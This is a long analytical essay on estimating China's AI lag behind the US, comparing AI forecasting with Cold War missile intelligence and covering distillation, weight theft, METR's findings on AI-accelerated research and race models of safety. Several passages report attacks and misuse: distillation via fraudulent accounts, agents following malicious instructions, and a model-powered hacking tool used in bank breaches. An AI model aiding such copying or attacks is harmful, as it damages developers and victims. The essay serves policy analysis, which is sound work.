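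Some apparent admissions help the speaker's case. McGuire, an American who wants to restrict China, writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. This strengthens the case for controlling chips, because it makes them the only American advantage left. Anthropic's concession has a similar use, because legally bought chips would explain DeepSeek's success without showing that the later controls had failed. Anthropic's concession should therefore count for less than Baker's.

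The analyst should then trace repeated figures to their origin. Anthropic's paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Those are the figures in McGuire's high scenario, so the two documents are probably one source. Anthropic deserves some credit for using them, since Huawei's percentages are even lower in McGuire's main scenario. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, also just under 4 percent, is better confirmation because it starts from Huawei's memory supply, though both calculations use the companies' published chip speeds.

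Tracing a figure to its source also shows what it measures. The Decoder describes the 4 percent as Huawei's share of Nvidia's "aggregate compute capacity," but McGuire was comparing one year's production. China's installed compute is about 14 percent of America's. A reader who took the 4 percent as a comparison of the two countries' installed compute would think the gap was more than three times as wide as it is.

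Finally, the analyst should ask for the data behind the claim. Anthropic could let an outside auditor examine a sample of the accounts it calls fraudulent. Nvidia could publish its sales by final destination as well as by billing address, and CAISI could list every Chinese model it has tested, including those whose results it hasn't released. Sources that can't share their evidence for legal or security reasons can still state a range, name the kind of evidence they have and say whether anyone who saw it disagreed. If a source offers no more than Altman did in 2017, the analyst should record the claim and leave the estimate unchanged.

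## Where AI differs from Cold War weapons

A Chinese developer can send a leading American model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, whereas Soviet engineers had no similar way to use American missiles to improve their own. This is one of several reasons why intelligence methods that more or less worked on missiles fail on AI.

### Learning from the leader's product

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher." The developer writes a large set of prompts covering the skills it wants, such as repairing faulty programs, and sends them to the teacher. It collects the answers and throws out the bad ones, for instance code that doesn't run. It then trains the student to reproduce the rest, one token at a time, by reducing this quantity:

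loss = −ln p, averaged over all the tokens in the teacher's answers

Here p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. The loss is 2.3 for a token the student gave a 10 percent chance, and 0.1 for one it gave a 90 percent chance. As the average loss falls, the student increasingly answers as the teacher would, even on similar prompts that weren't in the set.

Anthropic says MiniMax collected 13 million exchanges from Claude. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Meituan used to train LongCat. A developer therefore still has to build a strong model of its own before copied answers can help it much.

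Soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials began accusing Chinese companies of stealing from American ones. On July 21, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies that had built models on "theft" and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) describes Fable 5 as Anthropic's most powerful model. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee reported that much of China's apparent progress rested on what its developers had extracted through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

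Moonshot's silence and the Chinese embassy's flat denial reveal little, since either is about equally likely whether or not the charge is true.

Bessent's evidence is hard to weigh because "watermark" has more than one meaning. Strictly, it is a pattern that a developer plants in a model's output, and finding one in a Chinese model's output would be strong evidence of copying. But officials also use such words loosely, for example about a Chinese model that calls itself Claude. Text written by American models is widespread on the internet, so a model could learn to do this from its training data without anyone at the company opening a fraudulent account.

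In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) gives distillation less credit than the House committees do. He notes that every AI company distills, and that American companies do it with their own models. He objects only to the fraud. By his account, DeepSeek's R1 was efficient mainly because of a change in reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful answers. He also says Moonshot developed its own system for running many AI agents together. He expects that stopping the copying would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

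K3's weakness at hacking, alongside its good scores on general benchmarks, fits the accusation but doesn't prove it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 is weak at hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a data set collected from Claude would contain few good answers to them. The British and American testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured skills that ordinary customers can't use. If this explanation is right, a company that relies on distillation will be weaker in the skills the leader withholds from customers than in those it sells.

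The weakness did not last long in China as a whole. By September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks. Z.ai's engineers either developed the skill themselves or pieced it together from less closely guarded models. Either way, keeping Mythos Preview from the public had delayed China by only a few months.

Chinese developers can copy the AI models that American companies sell, so a forecast of Chinese AI depends on what those companies do. It needs two versions, one in which the companies keep selling their best models and one in which they stop or manage to block the copying. Cold War agencies could forecast the Soviet missile force without first forecasting American products, because an American decision to build a better missile did not give the Soviet Union one. The CIA's 1948 estimate of the Soviet bomb is still a warning, because a follower that learns from the leader won't keep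 to the leader's timetable.

### Stealing a finished model

Distillation copies part of a model's behavior, while someone who steals the weights, the file of parameters, has the model itself. A model the size of LongCat, with 1.6 trillion parameters stored at one byte each, takes up 1.6 terabytes. That would fit on a portable drive, or take about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit internet connection.

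Stolen weapons took much longer to use than a stolen AI model would. Soviet spies delivered the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists copied it closely but needed four years, largely because they first had to build a reactor and make the plutonium. Three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944, giving Soviet engineers a complete aircraft to take apart, but their copy did not fly until 1947.

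A thief who has the weights needs software to run them and enough chips to hold them. For 1.6 terabytes, that means a few dozen H100s, though running the model for millions of users would take many thousands. Stealing the weights doesn't give the thief the training data, the methods or the people who would build the next version. The thief catches up only to the stolen model, so if the victim keeps improving and the thief can't, the thief will be six months behind after six months.

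An average lag obscures the possibility of theft. If there is a 10 percent chance that China has stolen the best American model and a 90 percent chance that it is six months behind, the average is 5.4 months, which describes neither case. The estimator should give theft its own probability. Testing China's released models would not expose a theft unless the thief published the stolen model or something close to it. The best evidence would probably come from the victim's security staff, so an agency that studies only China could miss it.

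### How much outsiders see of an American company

During the missile gap dispute, American officials knew how many missiles the United States had and were unsure only of the Soviet number. With AI, they are uncertain about American capabilities as well as the rival's, because the best American models may be unreleased inside private companies.

METR has had the closest outside look at one of them. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that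 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Even that evidence was ambiguous, and METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen it were unsure how to combine it.

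Tests of public models would not have revealed the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who saw only those models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models show a sustained acceleration. Well-informed Americans had underestimated the speedup. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the question closely, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

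Outsiders also struggled to explain the Mythos jump. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the jump, quotes Anthropic's statement that the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but would not share the details.

The company's public statements also differed slightly from its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same document and considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's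 early-warning threshold.

METR had Anthropic's permission, its data and eleven weeks to estimate the company's pace, and the top of its range was still more than twice the bottom. No outsider has published anything comparable about DeepSeek or Moonshot. An estimate of China's unreleased models with a narrower range than METR's should rest on unusually good secret evidence.

### When AI speeds up AI research

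Unlike a hidden missile, a hidden AI model can help its owner build a better one by writing code and running experiments. If that help doubles a company's rate of progress and the company keeps its work secret for six months, outsiders miss as much progress as they used to see in a year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help the researchers must be getting. She works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment and saw only the public version. Progress comes from bigger training runs and from better methods. If the runs grow no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra speed:

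required speedup in methods = 2 + (old growth from compute ÷ old growth from methods)

If compute used to contribute half as much as methods, the speedup in methods must be 2.5, and if they contributed equally it must be 3. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally, so that doubling both doubles progress but doubling labor alone multiplies it by only √2. The speedup in labor must then be the square of the speedup in methods. To allow for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses a range of 2 to 3 for methods, which gives 4 to 9 for labor. She raises this to about 10 because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

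She argues that progress could compound very quickly if that help keeps growing. The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak support, because one number comes from a deliberately simple model and the other from people's impressions of their own productivity.

Some evidence suggests that the compounding could stall. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. AI may be speeding up the parts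 of research that a computer can check, while people remain the bottleneck in choosing what to try.

Released models are becoming a less complete guide to what their developers have. Missile analysts allowed for sites they had not found, and AI analysts can similarly allow for unreleased models. They can look up how long each Chinese company took to release its last few models after finishing them, and use those delays to estimate a range for the capability of its best unreleased model. The range should widen if releases become rarer. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, outside testers would lose their best evidence.

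### How quickly an estimate goes stale

METR measures AI progress by the 50 percent time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in a human expert's time, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. The horizon of the best public models rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. That is a doubling every 4.2 months, reasonably close to the paper's estimate given that the longest tasks are new.

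The Soviet ICBM force grew from 91 launchers in mid-1963 to 1,371 in mid-1970, which means it doubled about every 21 or 22 months. This was the buildup that American forecasters found too fast to follow. If T is the doubling time, the true figure grows by this factor in t months:

growth since the estimate = 2^(t ÷ T)

| Age of the estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, 1963–1970 | Length of task AI can do, 2026 |
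|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.03 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 2.2 times | about 100 times |

In September 1961 the high end of the agencies' range for Soviet launchers was two and a half times the low end. At its later rate of growth, the Soviet missile force would have taken more than two years to grow by that factor. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that leading AI models can complete grows by that factor in less than five months. It would have nearly quadrupled during the seven months the House committees spent investigating Chinese models.

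A two-year forecast of the length of tasks AI can do covers nearly seven doublings, as many as the missile buildup would have gone through in twelve years. In the later 1960s, the agencies' forecasts were generally good for only about a year ahead, which is equivalent, in doublings, to about two months in AI. Launchers and task lengths are different sorts of quantity, though, and a model that can do tasks ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous.

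Some parts of an AI estimate stay accurate longer than others. If both countries improve at the same rate, the lag in months stays the same while each side's level changes completely. Buildings also change slowly. An estimator should date the chip count, the test scores and the lag separately, and replace each when it goes out of date instead of waiting to redo the whole document. The agencies set a decent example in September 1961, when they issued a new estimate only three months after the previous one.

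### No number of models is enough

Missile planners could at least tell when more weapons would stop mattering. In the 1960s, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Congress that 400 one-megaton warheads could destroy about three quarters of Soviet industry, and that 800 would destroy only slightly more. Once each side could absorb an attack and still retaliate on that scale, a lead of a few hundred missiles meant little.

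Nobody has worked out an equivalent for AI. A developer can copy a finished model for almost nothing, so counting models is pointless, and the same model may help one user repair software and another break into a bank. The House committees describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. Breaching those banks didn't require the best model in the world.

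It is therefore better to ask an estimator about a specific task and user than to ask who is ahead. For example, when will a Chinese model that anyone can download be able to take over a weakly defended company network in nine out of ten attempts? Officials can act on an answer to that question, and testers can later check whether it was right.

Private ownership also changes where the evidence is, because Chinese models, unlike Soviet missiles, have American customers. The committees took documents or briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and they reviewed companies' internal evaluations of Chinese models. Those records can show whether a model is useful in ordinary work, which benchmarks often miss. They don't show how many copies are running, because users can download, alter and rename a model without telling anyone.

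### The view from Beijing

American analysts know China's models better than its compute, because they can download many of its best models but have to guess at the number of smuggled chips. Chinese analysts probably face almost the reverse problem. American companies publish a good deal about their chips, as SpaceX did before it sold shares, but don't release the weights of their best models.

A Chinese tester who gets access to Claude is still limited by its safeguards. When the model refuses a hacking request, the tester can't easily tell whether it could have done the task. The British and American institutes avoided this problem because the companies let them test with safeguards off. Chinese estimates based on the public versions could therefore badly understate what the American government can use.

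METR's findings could push those estimates the other way. A Chinese reader learns that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as before, but redactions hide most of the evidence. The company went public at about the same time and stood to gain from looking fast. METR took no payment from it, which makes the conclusion more credible, but the reader still has to take METR's word for much of it. In 1960, Soviet secrecy helped persuade Americans that the Soviets had missiles that did not exist. American secrecy could likewise persuade Beijing that it has less time than it does, and make stealing weights more attractive. Anyone estimating what China will do next has to consider what Chinese officials believe about American AI, which may be inaccurate.

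### Are chips like uranium?

People who compare AI chips to fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons, can accept all these differences and still defend the comparison. Both are physical goods that only a few very complicated plants can produce. Inspectors can count them, and a government that wants a large secret program has to divert some or make its own. The Soviet Union still had to make plutonium after it stole bomb plans, just as a thief who stole a model's weights would still need chips to run it on a large scale.

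The comparison may improve as AI takes over more research. In Cotra's simple model, progress in methods depends on labor and experimental compute. If AI does most of the labor, chips supply both. The country with more chips would have more of both, and a chip count would be a better guide to its future progress than it is today. This is a strong reason to keep counting chips even when a model like K3 makes the count look irrelevant.

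The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors rely on these figures to convert a missing quantity of material into a number of possible weapons. The analogy with AI fails here because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. If the requirement halves every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.6 × 10^24 in four years, or one sixty-fourth as many. Weapon designers also learned to use less plutonium, but the reduction was far smaller.

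Chips are also easier to repurpose than nuclear material. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so a hidden stock of it suggests a weapons program, while a hidden cluster of AI chips may belong to a video company avoiding export controls. Chips can also be used remotely. A Chinese developer can rent them in Malaysia and work over the internet, whereas a bomb maker needs physical possession of the plutonium.

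An estimator can still use a chip count as inspectors use uranium accounts, to set an upper limit on what a rival could be doing. The limit is firmest for the number of copies of a model the rival can run at once, and much weaker for the date when it will first build a model of a given ability. Unlike the CIA's uranium analysts, who did not know about new mines, an analyst today could know about every chip in China and still get that date wrong by using last year's figure for how many chips such a model needs.

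## Writing the estimate and weighing the cost of error

Officials who ask how far China is behind usually have a decision to make, so the estimator should answer with a probability and a date. Suppose the question is whether a Chinese developer will have a model, released or not, as good as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by June 30, 2027. Several of the inputs below are judgments, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

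### A worked estimate

"As good" needs a definition that testers can apply later. Here it means scoring no more than 50 points below Fable 5.2 on CAISI's scale, using tests that CAISI fixes in advance, including some held-out ones. At 50 points below, a model's odds of solving a given task are about a quarter lower. A stolen copy of Fable 5.2 doesn't count. If the Chinese model is still unreleased in June, the answer may not come out until months later.

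Published lags measure the time between the two models' releases, so an analyst has to subtract the time the Chinese developer held its model back. How long Anthropic held Fable 5.2 back doesn't matter, because the lag starts at that model's release.

Months until a Chinese equal exists = measured lag − Chinese release delay + expected change in the lag

CAISI's broad comparisons in 2026 found lags of 8 and 6 months. Private benchmarks have shown longer gaps, while a popular public index put the newest Chinese model only two months behind. A reasonable starting estimate for the lag is 6.5 months, give or take 3. For the release delay, a reasonable estimate is one month, give or take one. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, but outsiders don't know how long the model had been finished before then.

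The adjustment for compute should include only changes since CAISI's tests. China's chip shortage had already slowed the models CAISI tested, so adding months for it would count it twice. Since then, American developers seem to be speeding up, and the November rule on remote access may deprive Chinese companies of some of the million or so H100e they rent. Huawei's growing output works in the other direction. The net adjustment is an additional 1.5 months, give or take 2.5.

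The sum is 7 months, which from mid-November 2026 runs to mid-June 2027. If each "give or take" covers 80 percent of the possibilities and the errors are unrelated, the combined uncertainty is:

√(3² + 1² + 2.5²) ≈ 4 months

The 80 percent range is therefore 3 to 11 months. A bell curve with that center and width gives these chances:

| Date | Chance that a Chinese developer has an equal of Fable 5.2 |
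|---|---|
| March 31, 2027 | 21% |
| June 30, 2027 | 56% |
| September 30, 2027 | 87% |
| December 31, 2027 | 98% |

The last figure is too high because the curve leaves out rare events, such as a war over Taiwan, that could set Chinese developers back by a year. A figure of 90 percent would be more sensible.

There is also less independent evidence than the number of published figures suggests. Both long estimates of the lag come from CAISI, whose tests overlapped, and several of the short ones come from one company's index. Much of the evidence that American developers are speeding up comes from data from Anthropic, which also makes the model in the question. If all three inputs were wrong in the same direction, the range would be two weeks to more than 13 months.

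Analysts will disagree mostly about the measured lag. One who trusts public indexes might start from 3 months, which raises the chance for June 30 to 90 percent. Another who trusts private benchmarks might start from 9 months and get 26 percent. A dissenter should say which input is wrong, so that readers know what evidence would settle the argument. The finished judgment can be short:

> There is about a 55 percent chance that a Chinese developer will have a model equal to Claude Fable 5.2 by June 30, 2027, and about a 20 percent chance by March 31. The main uncertainty is how far Chinese models trail on tests their developers have not seen. One analyst dissents, putting the chance at 90 percent, and gives more weight to public indexes.

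The estimator should also list, with dates, what would change the figure.

| Sign | Deadline | New chance for June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A released Chinese model equals Fable 5.1 on held-out tests | January 31, 2027 | 74% |
| Chinese companies lose most of their rented chips, at a cost of one month | February 28, 2027 | 44% |
| No Chinese developer has released an equal of Fable 5.2 | April 30, 2027 | 45% |

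Fable 5.1 came out around September 1, so matching it by the end of January would mean a lag of at most five months. The April figure is based on the assumption that if nobody has released an equally capable model by then, nobody had one a month earlier.

### What the US government publishes

American intelligence agencies are much less specific in public. ODNI (2026), the annual threat assessment that their coordinating office released on March 18, has about a page on AI. It calls China "the most capable competitor" and says that China aims to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030. It adds that China is using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships to spread AI at home and abroad. The passage gives no figures for China's chips or the quality of its models, and it doesn't estimate how far China lags behind the United States.

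In the same document, the agencies expect the number of missiles that threaten the American homeland to increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Anyone with the right data can check that forecast in 2035, but it is hard to say what would prove the AI passage wrong. The agencies may have classified AI figures.

Small changes in wording from year to year are hard to interpret. In 2025 the agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, according to Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US*. In 2026 they stated the aim without a probability. In 2025 they also expected China's military to use language models to create fake news, but Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the 2026 edition leaves out disinformation. Readers can't tell whether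 the agencies changed their minds or just shortened the text.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to evaluate the national security risks of leading Chinese models. CAISI has carried out the published tests, which give numerical results only for models that outsiders can use.

Remler (2026) complains in *Red Lines*, a report for the think tank CNAS, that by June the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. He wants an assessment within 72 hours of each release and a public report on China's AI industry twice a year. He also wants the Energy Department to run a classified testing program and the State Department to meet with allies every month.

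Seventy-two hours is enough for short automated tests, but probably not for long hacking exercises or finding out how a model works best. The first assessment should therefore be marked preliminary and give a date for the full one. Classified testing has a clearer advantage, because testers could use secret software flaws and keep the questions out of future training data. A report every six months would be frequent enough to track data centers but not model scores. It would also come from the department that enforces export controls, which is a good reason to let other agencies print dissents in it.

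Remler argues that the government should measure what Chinese models can do, regardless of who is ahead. He thinks rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. The argument is good, though one of his own main findings is a comparison: agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. Naming a particular model in the question, as the worked estimate does, partly answers his objection, because Fable 5.2 will be just as capable next June however good the newest American model is by then.

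### Team B

In 1976 the US government tried having outsiders compete with its own analysts. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, believed the NIEs had been underestimating Soviet strategic weapons. It was right about the missile buildup of the late 1960s. Its chairman proposed a competing analysis to President Ford in August 1975. The CIA's director, William Colby, put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

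According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), three outside panels, together known as Team B, saw the same secret data as the government's analysts, or Team A, who were already writing the 1976 National Intelligence Estimate. Two panels studied the technical questions of missile accuracy and air defense. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives.

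Pipes's panel had at most twelve weeks to work. Its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), explains that the organizers deliberately chose people known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The panel accused the NIE drafters of mirror-imaging, that is, of assuming that Soviet leaders, like Americans generally, regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and wanted weapons mainly to deter an attack. It also thought the drafters relied too heavily on satellites and sensors and neglected what Soviet leaders and officers wrote. It concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war, and that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

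Most of this turned out to be wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but Garthoff gives the real figure as 235. It described a military buildup without economic limits, but Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending and would keep it slow for nine years. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without sound. Team B took even this lack of evidence as a reason for concern, but the threat never materialized.

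In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used Soviet archives to check estimates of Soviet missile accuracy, measured as the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. For the first Soviet missiles with several separately aimed warheads, the agencies estimated 470 meters before Team B and about 400 meters afterwards, but the true figure was 650 to 700 meters. For the improved missiles of the late 1970s, the agencies estimated 220 to 280 meters, while Soviet planners' own figures were 350 to 400 meters.

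These errors mattered because a warhead has to land very close to a missile silo to destroy it. In 1981 the agencies judged that Soviet missiles could destroy 75 to 80 percent of America's Minuteman silos in a well-executed strike. Podvig calculates that the missiles barely reached that level in 1991. The agencies knew how many missiles there were but overestimated what those missiles could do.

The Senate committee considered the technical panels the most successful part of the exercise because the two sides had listened to each other. It criticized Pipes's panel as one-sided. But the official figure for accuracy then moved further from the truth. Garthoff attributes such changes to new evidence, not to Team B's arguments. Senator Malcolm Wallop had complained that the committee was judging the quality of the estimates without asking which were correct. Podvig's figures support Wallop's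 complaint, although they count against the side he was defending.

Team B's defenders had a reasonable case for the design. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that an exercise meant to find out why past estimates were too low should use people who had thought so at the time. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used skeptics of the missile gap. Wallop listed a decade of failed predictions, first that the Soviets would not try to match the American missile force and then that they would not go far beyond it. Senator Gary Hart replied that "competitive analysis" was little more than cover for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker.

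The panel correctly identified a fault in the 1960s estimates, but its own account of Soviet thinking could still be wrong. After the Cold War, former Soviet officials told interviewers that they had felt insecure even with more ICBMs than the United States, because they thought Washington was preparing a first strike. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes how they saw in satellite photographs that American silos were so lightly protected that they seemed to make sense only for striking first.

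Moynihan also noted that Team B's views had gone from heresy to respectability in about a year. *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, written a decade after the exercise, links Team B to America's later move away from relying on the threat of mutual destruction. Both observations are about opinion in Washington, so they are not evidence about the Soviet Union.

For AI, a government could commission two outside teams, one that thinks China is close behind and one that thinks it is far behind. Both would give probabilities for the same dated questions, such as the one about Fable 5.2, and someone would score their answers. Moynihan wanted to judge estimators by how well they had predicted events. Checking predictions about Soviet weapons took ten years or more, but most of the AI answers would arrive within one. The teams should also argue in writing. The 1976 debate tested confidence as much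 as evidence, because the agencies sent fairly junior analysts to face famous and articulate opponents.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Overestimating a rival can start or speed up a race. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. In AI, a company that believes a Chinese rival is weeks behind may release a model before it finishes testing. Underestimating a rival means its advances come as a surprise. If hospitals and banks expect Chinese models that can carry out complete cyberattacks to arrive next year, and Z.ai publishes one this autumn, they will not have fixed their software in time.

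The two costs differ from one decision to another, which a simple rule makes clear. A precaution is worth taking when:

Chance of the event > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

Suppose, with invented figures, that repairing vital software by June would cost $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if a Chinese equal of Fable 5.2 existed. The repairs are worthwhile if the chance that it exists is above 10 percent. Suppose also that an American company could skip three months of safety tests, at an expected cost of $8 billion in accidents, and would gain $10 billion only if the Chinese model existed. Skipping the tests makes sense only if the chance is above 80 percent. If the estimate is 55 percent, officials should pay for the repairs and the company should finish its tests. The dissenting analyst, who puts the chance at 90 percent, would agree about the repairs but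 favor skipping the tests.

Raising the estimate from 55 to 85 percent as a precaution against hacking would therefore make the country less safe, because it would give the company a reason to skip its tests. The estimator should report the most accurate probability, and officials should weigh the consequences of error when they decide. Hart made a similar objection to Team B. He thought worst-case analysis had value but should not replace the CIA director's judgment of what was likely.

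### Would better information make a race safer?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowing more about rivals can make an AI race more dangerous. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

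A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the follower would have to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. That would be worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when:

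*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

This is as safe as the leader can be without falling behind. With full enmity and a lead of 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe.

The table shows the average chance of disaster for three races, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
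|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In the first race, each step toward fuller information raises the danger. Teams that know only their own capabilities take risks when they are weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams know everyone's capabilities, even a strong leader takes risks if its rival is close. The last column shows an exception, which the paper also notes. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams are safer knowing one another's capabilities than knowing only their own.

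Nobody in this model is ever mistaken about a rival, but we can use the rule for the leader's safety to see what a mistake would do. We assume full enmity, a follower that knows the truth, and a leader that acts on its own estimate of its lead.

| True lead | Lead the leader believes it has | Leader's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | leader | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | leader | 60% |
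| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | leader | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | follower | 60% |

In this simple case, a leader that overestimates its rival still wins the race but triples the chance of disaster for no benefit. A leader that underestimates its rival loses the race, but the chance of disaster is the same as if it had judged the rival correctly. Overestimation therefore harms everyone, while underestimation harms mainly the leader. That explains why a safety researcher might worry more about overestimation and a national security official more about underestimation.

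Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. Two states compete, and the one with the higher score only has a better chance:

Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × lead in score))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 73 percent of the time if *m* is 2, and 99 percent if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the higher score always wins, and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

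Public knowledge of both states' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6 in the main simulation, but safer when *m* is lower and luck matters more. A state gains little by cutting safety when the outcome depends largely on chance, so even close rivals who know each other's capabilities have less reason to do it. But if capabilities are private, weak states still take risks, and luck lets them win more often.

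Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race as an example of the danger of secrecy. They suggest that the United States might not have built more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965 if Moscow had credibly revealed how few it had. The example fits their model only loosely, because nobody in the model can bluff, and building more missiles is different from skipping safety tests.

It is uncertain whether AI is a high-*m* race. Developers improve their AI systems largely by known methods, so the one with more chips and better engineers should usually stay ahead, which suggests a high *m*. But even well-informed people struggled to explain the jump in capability that came with Claude Mythos, and a follower can learn from the leader's outputs. Nobody has measured *m* for AI, so the race models can't show how much governments should reveal.

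The model fits AI better when it is extended so that the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, because a Chinese or American AI model that comes second can still cause an accident. In this version, each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. With full enmity and no information, if winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, states that would otherwise choose less than complete safety choose half as much safety.

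In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, the follower's behavior depends on hostility as well as on the gap. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up. An estimate of the gap is therefore not enough to predict whether a follower will take risks.

All these models leave out a good deal. In the first two, safety work always slows a team down, although a company may sell more of an AI system that customers trust. All of them also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, although American and Chinese companies compete with domestic rivals as well as with each other.

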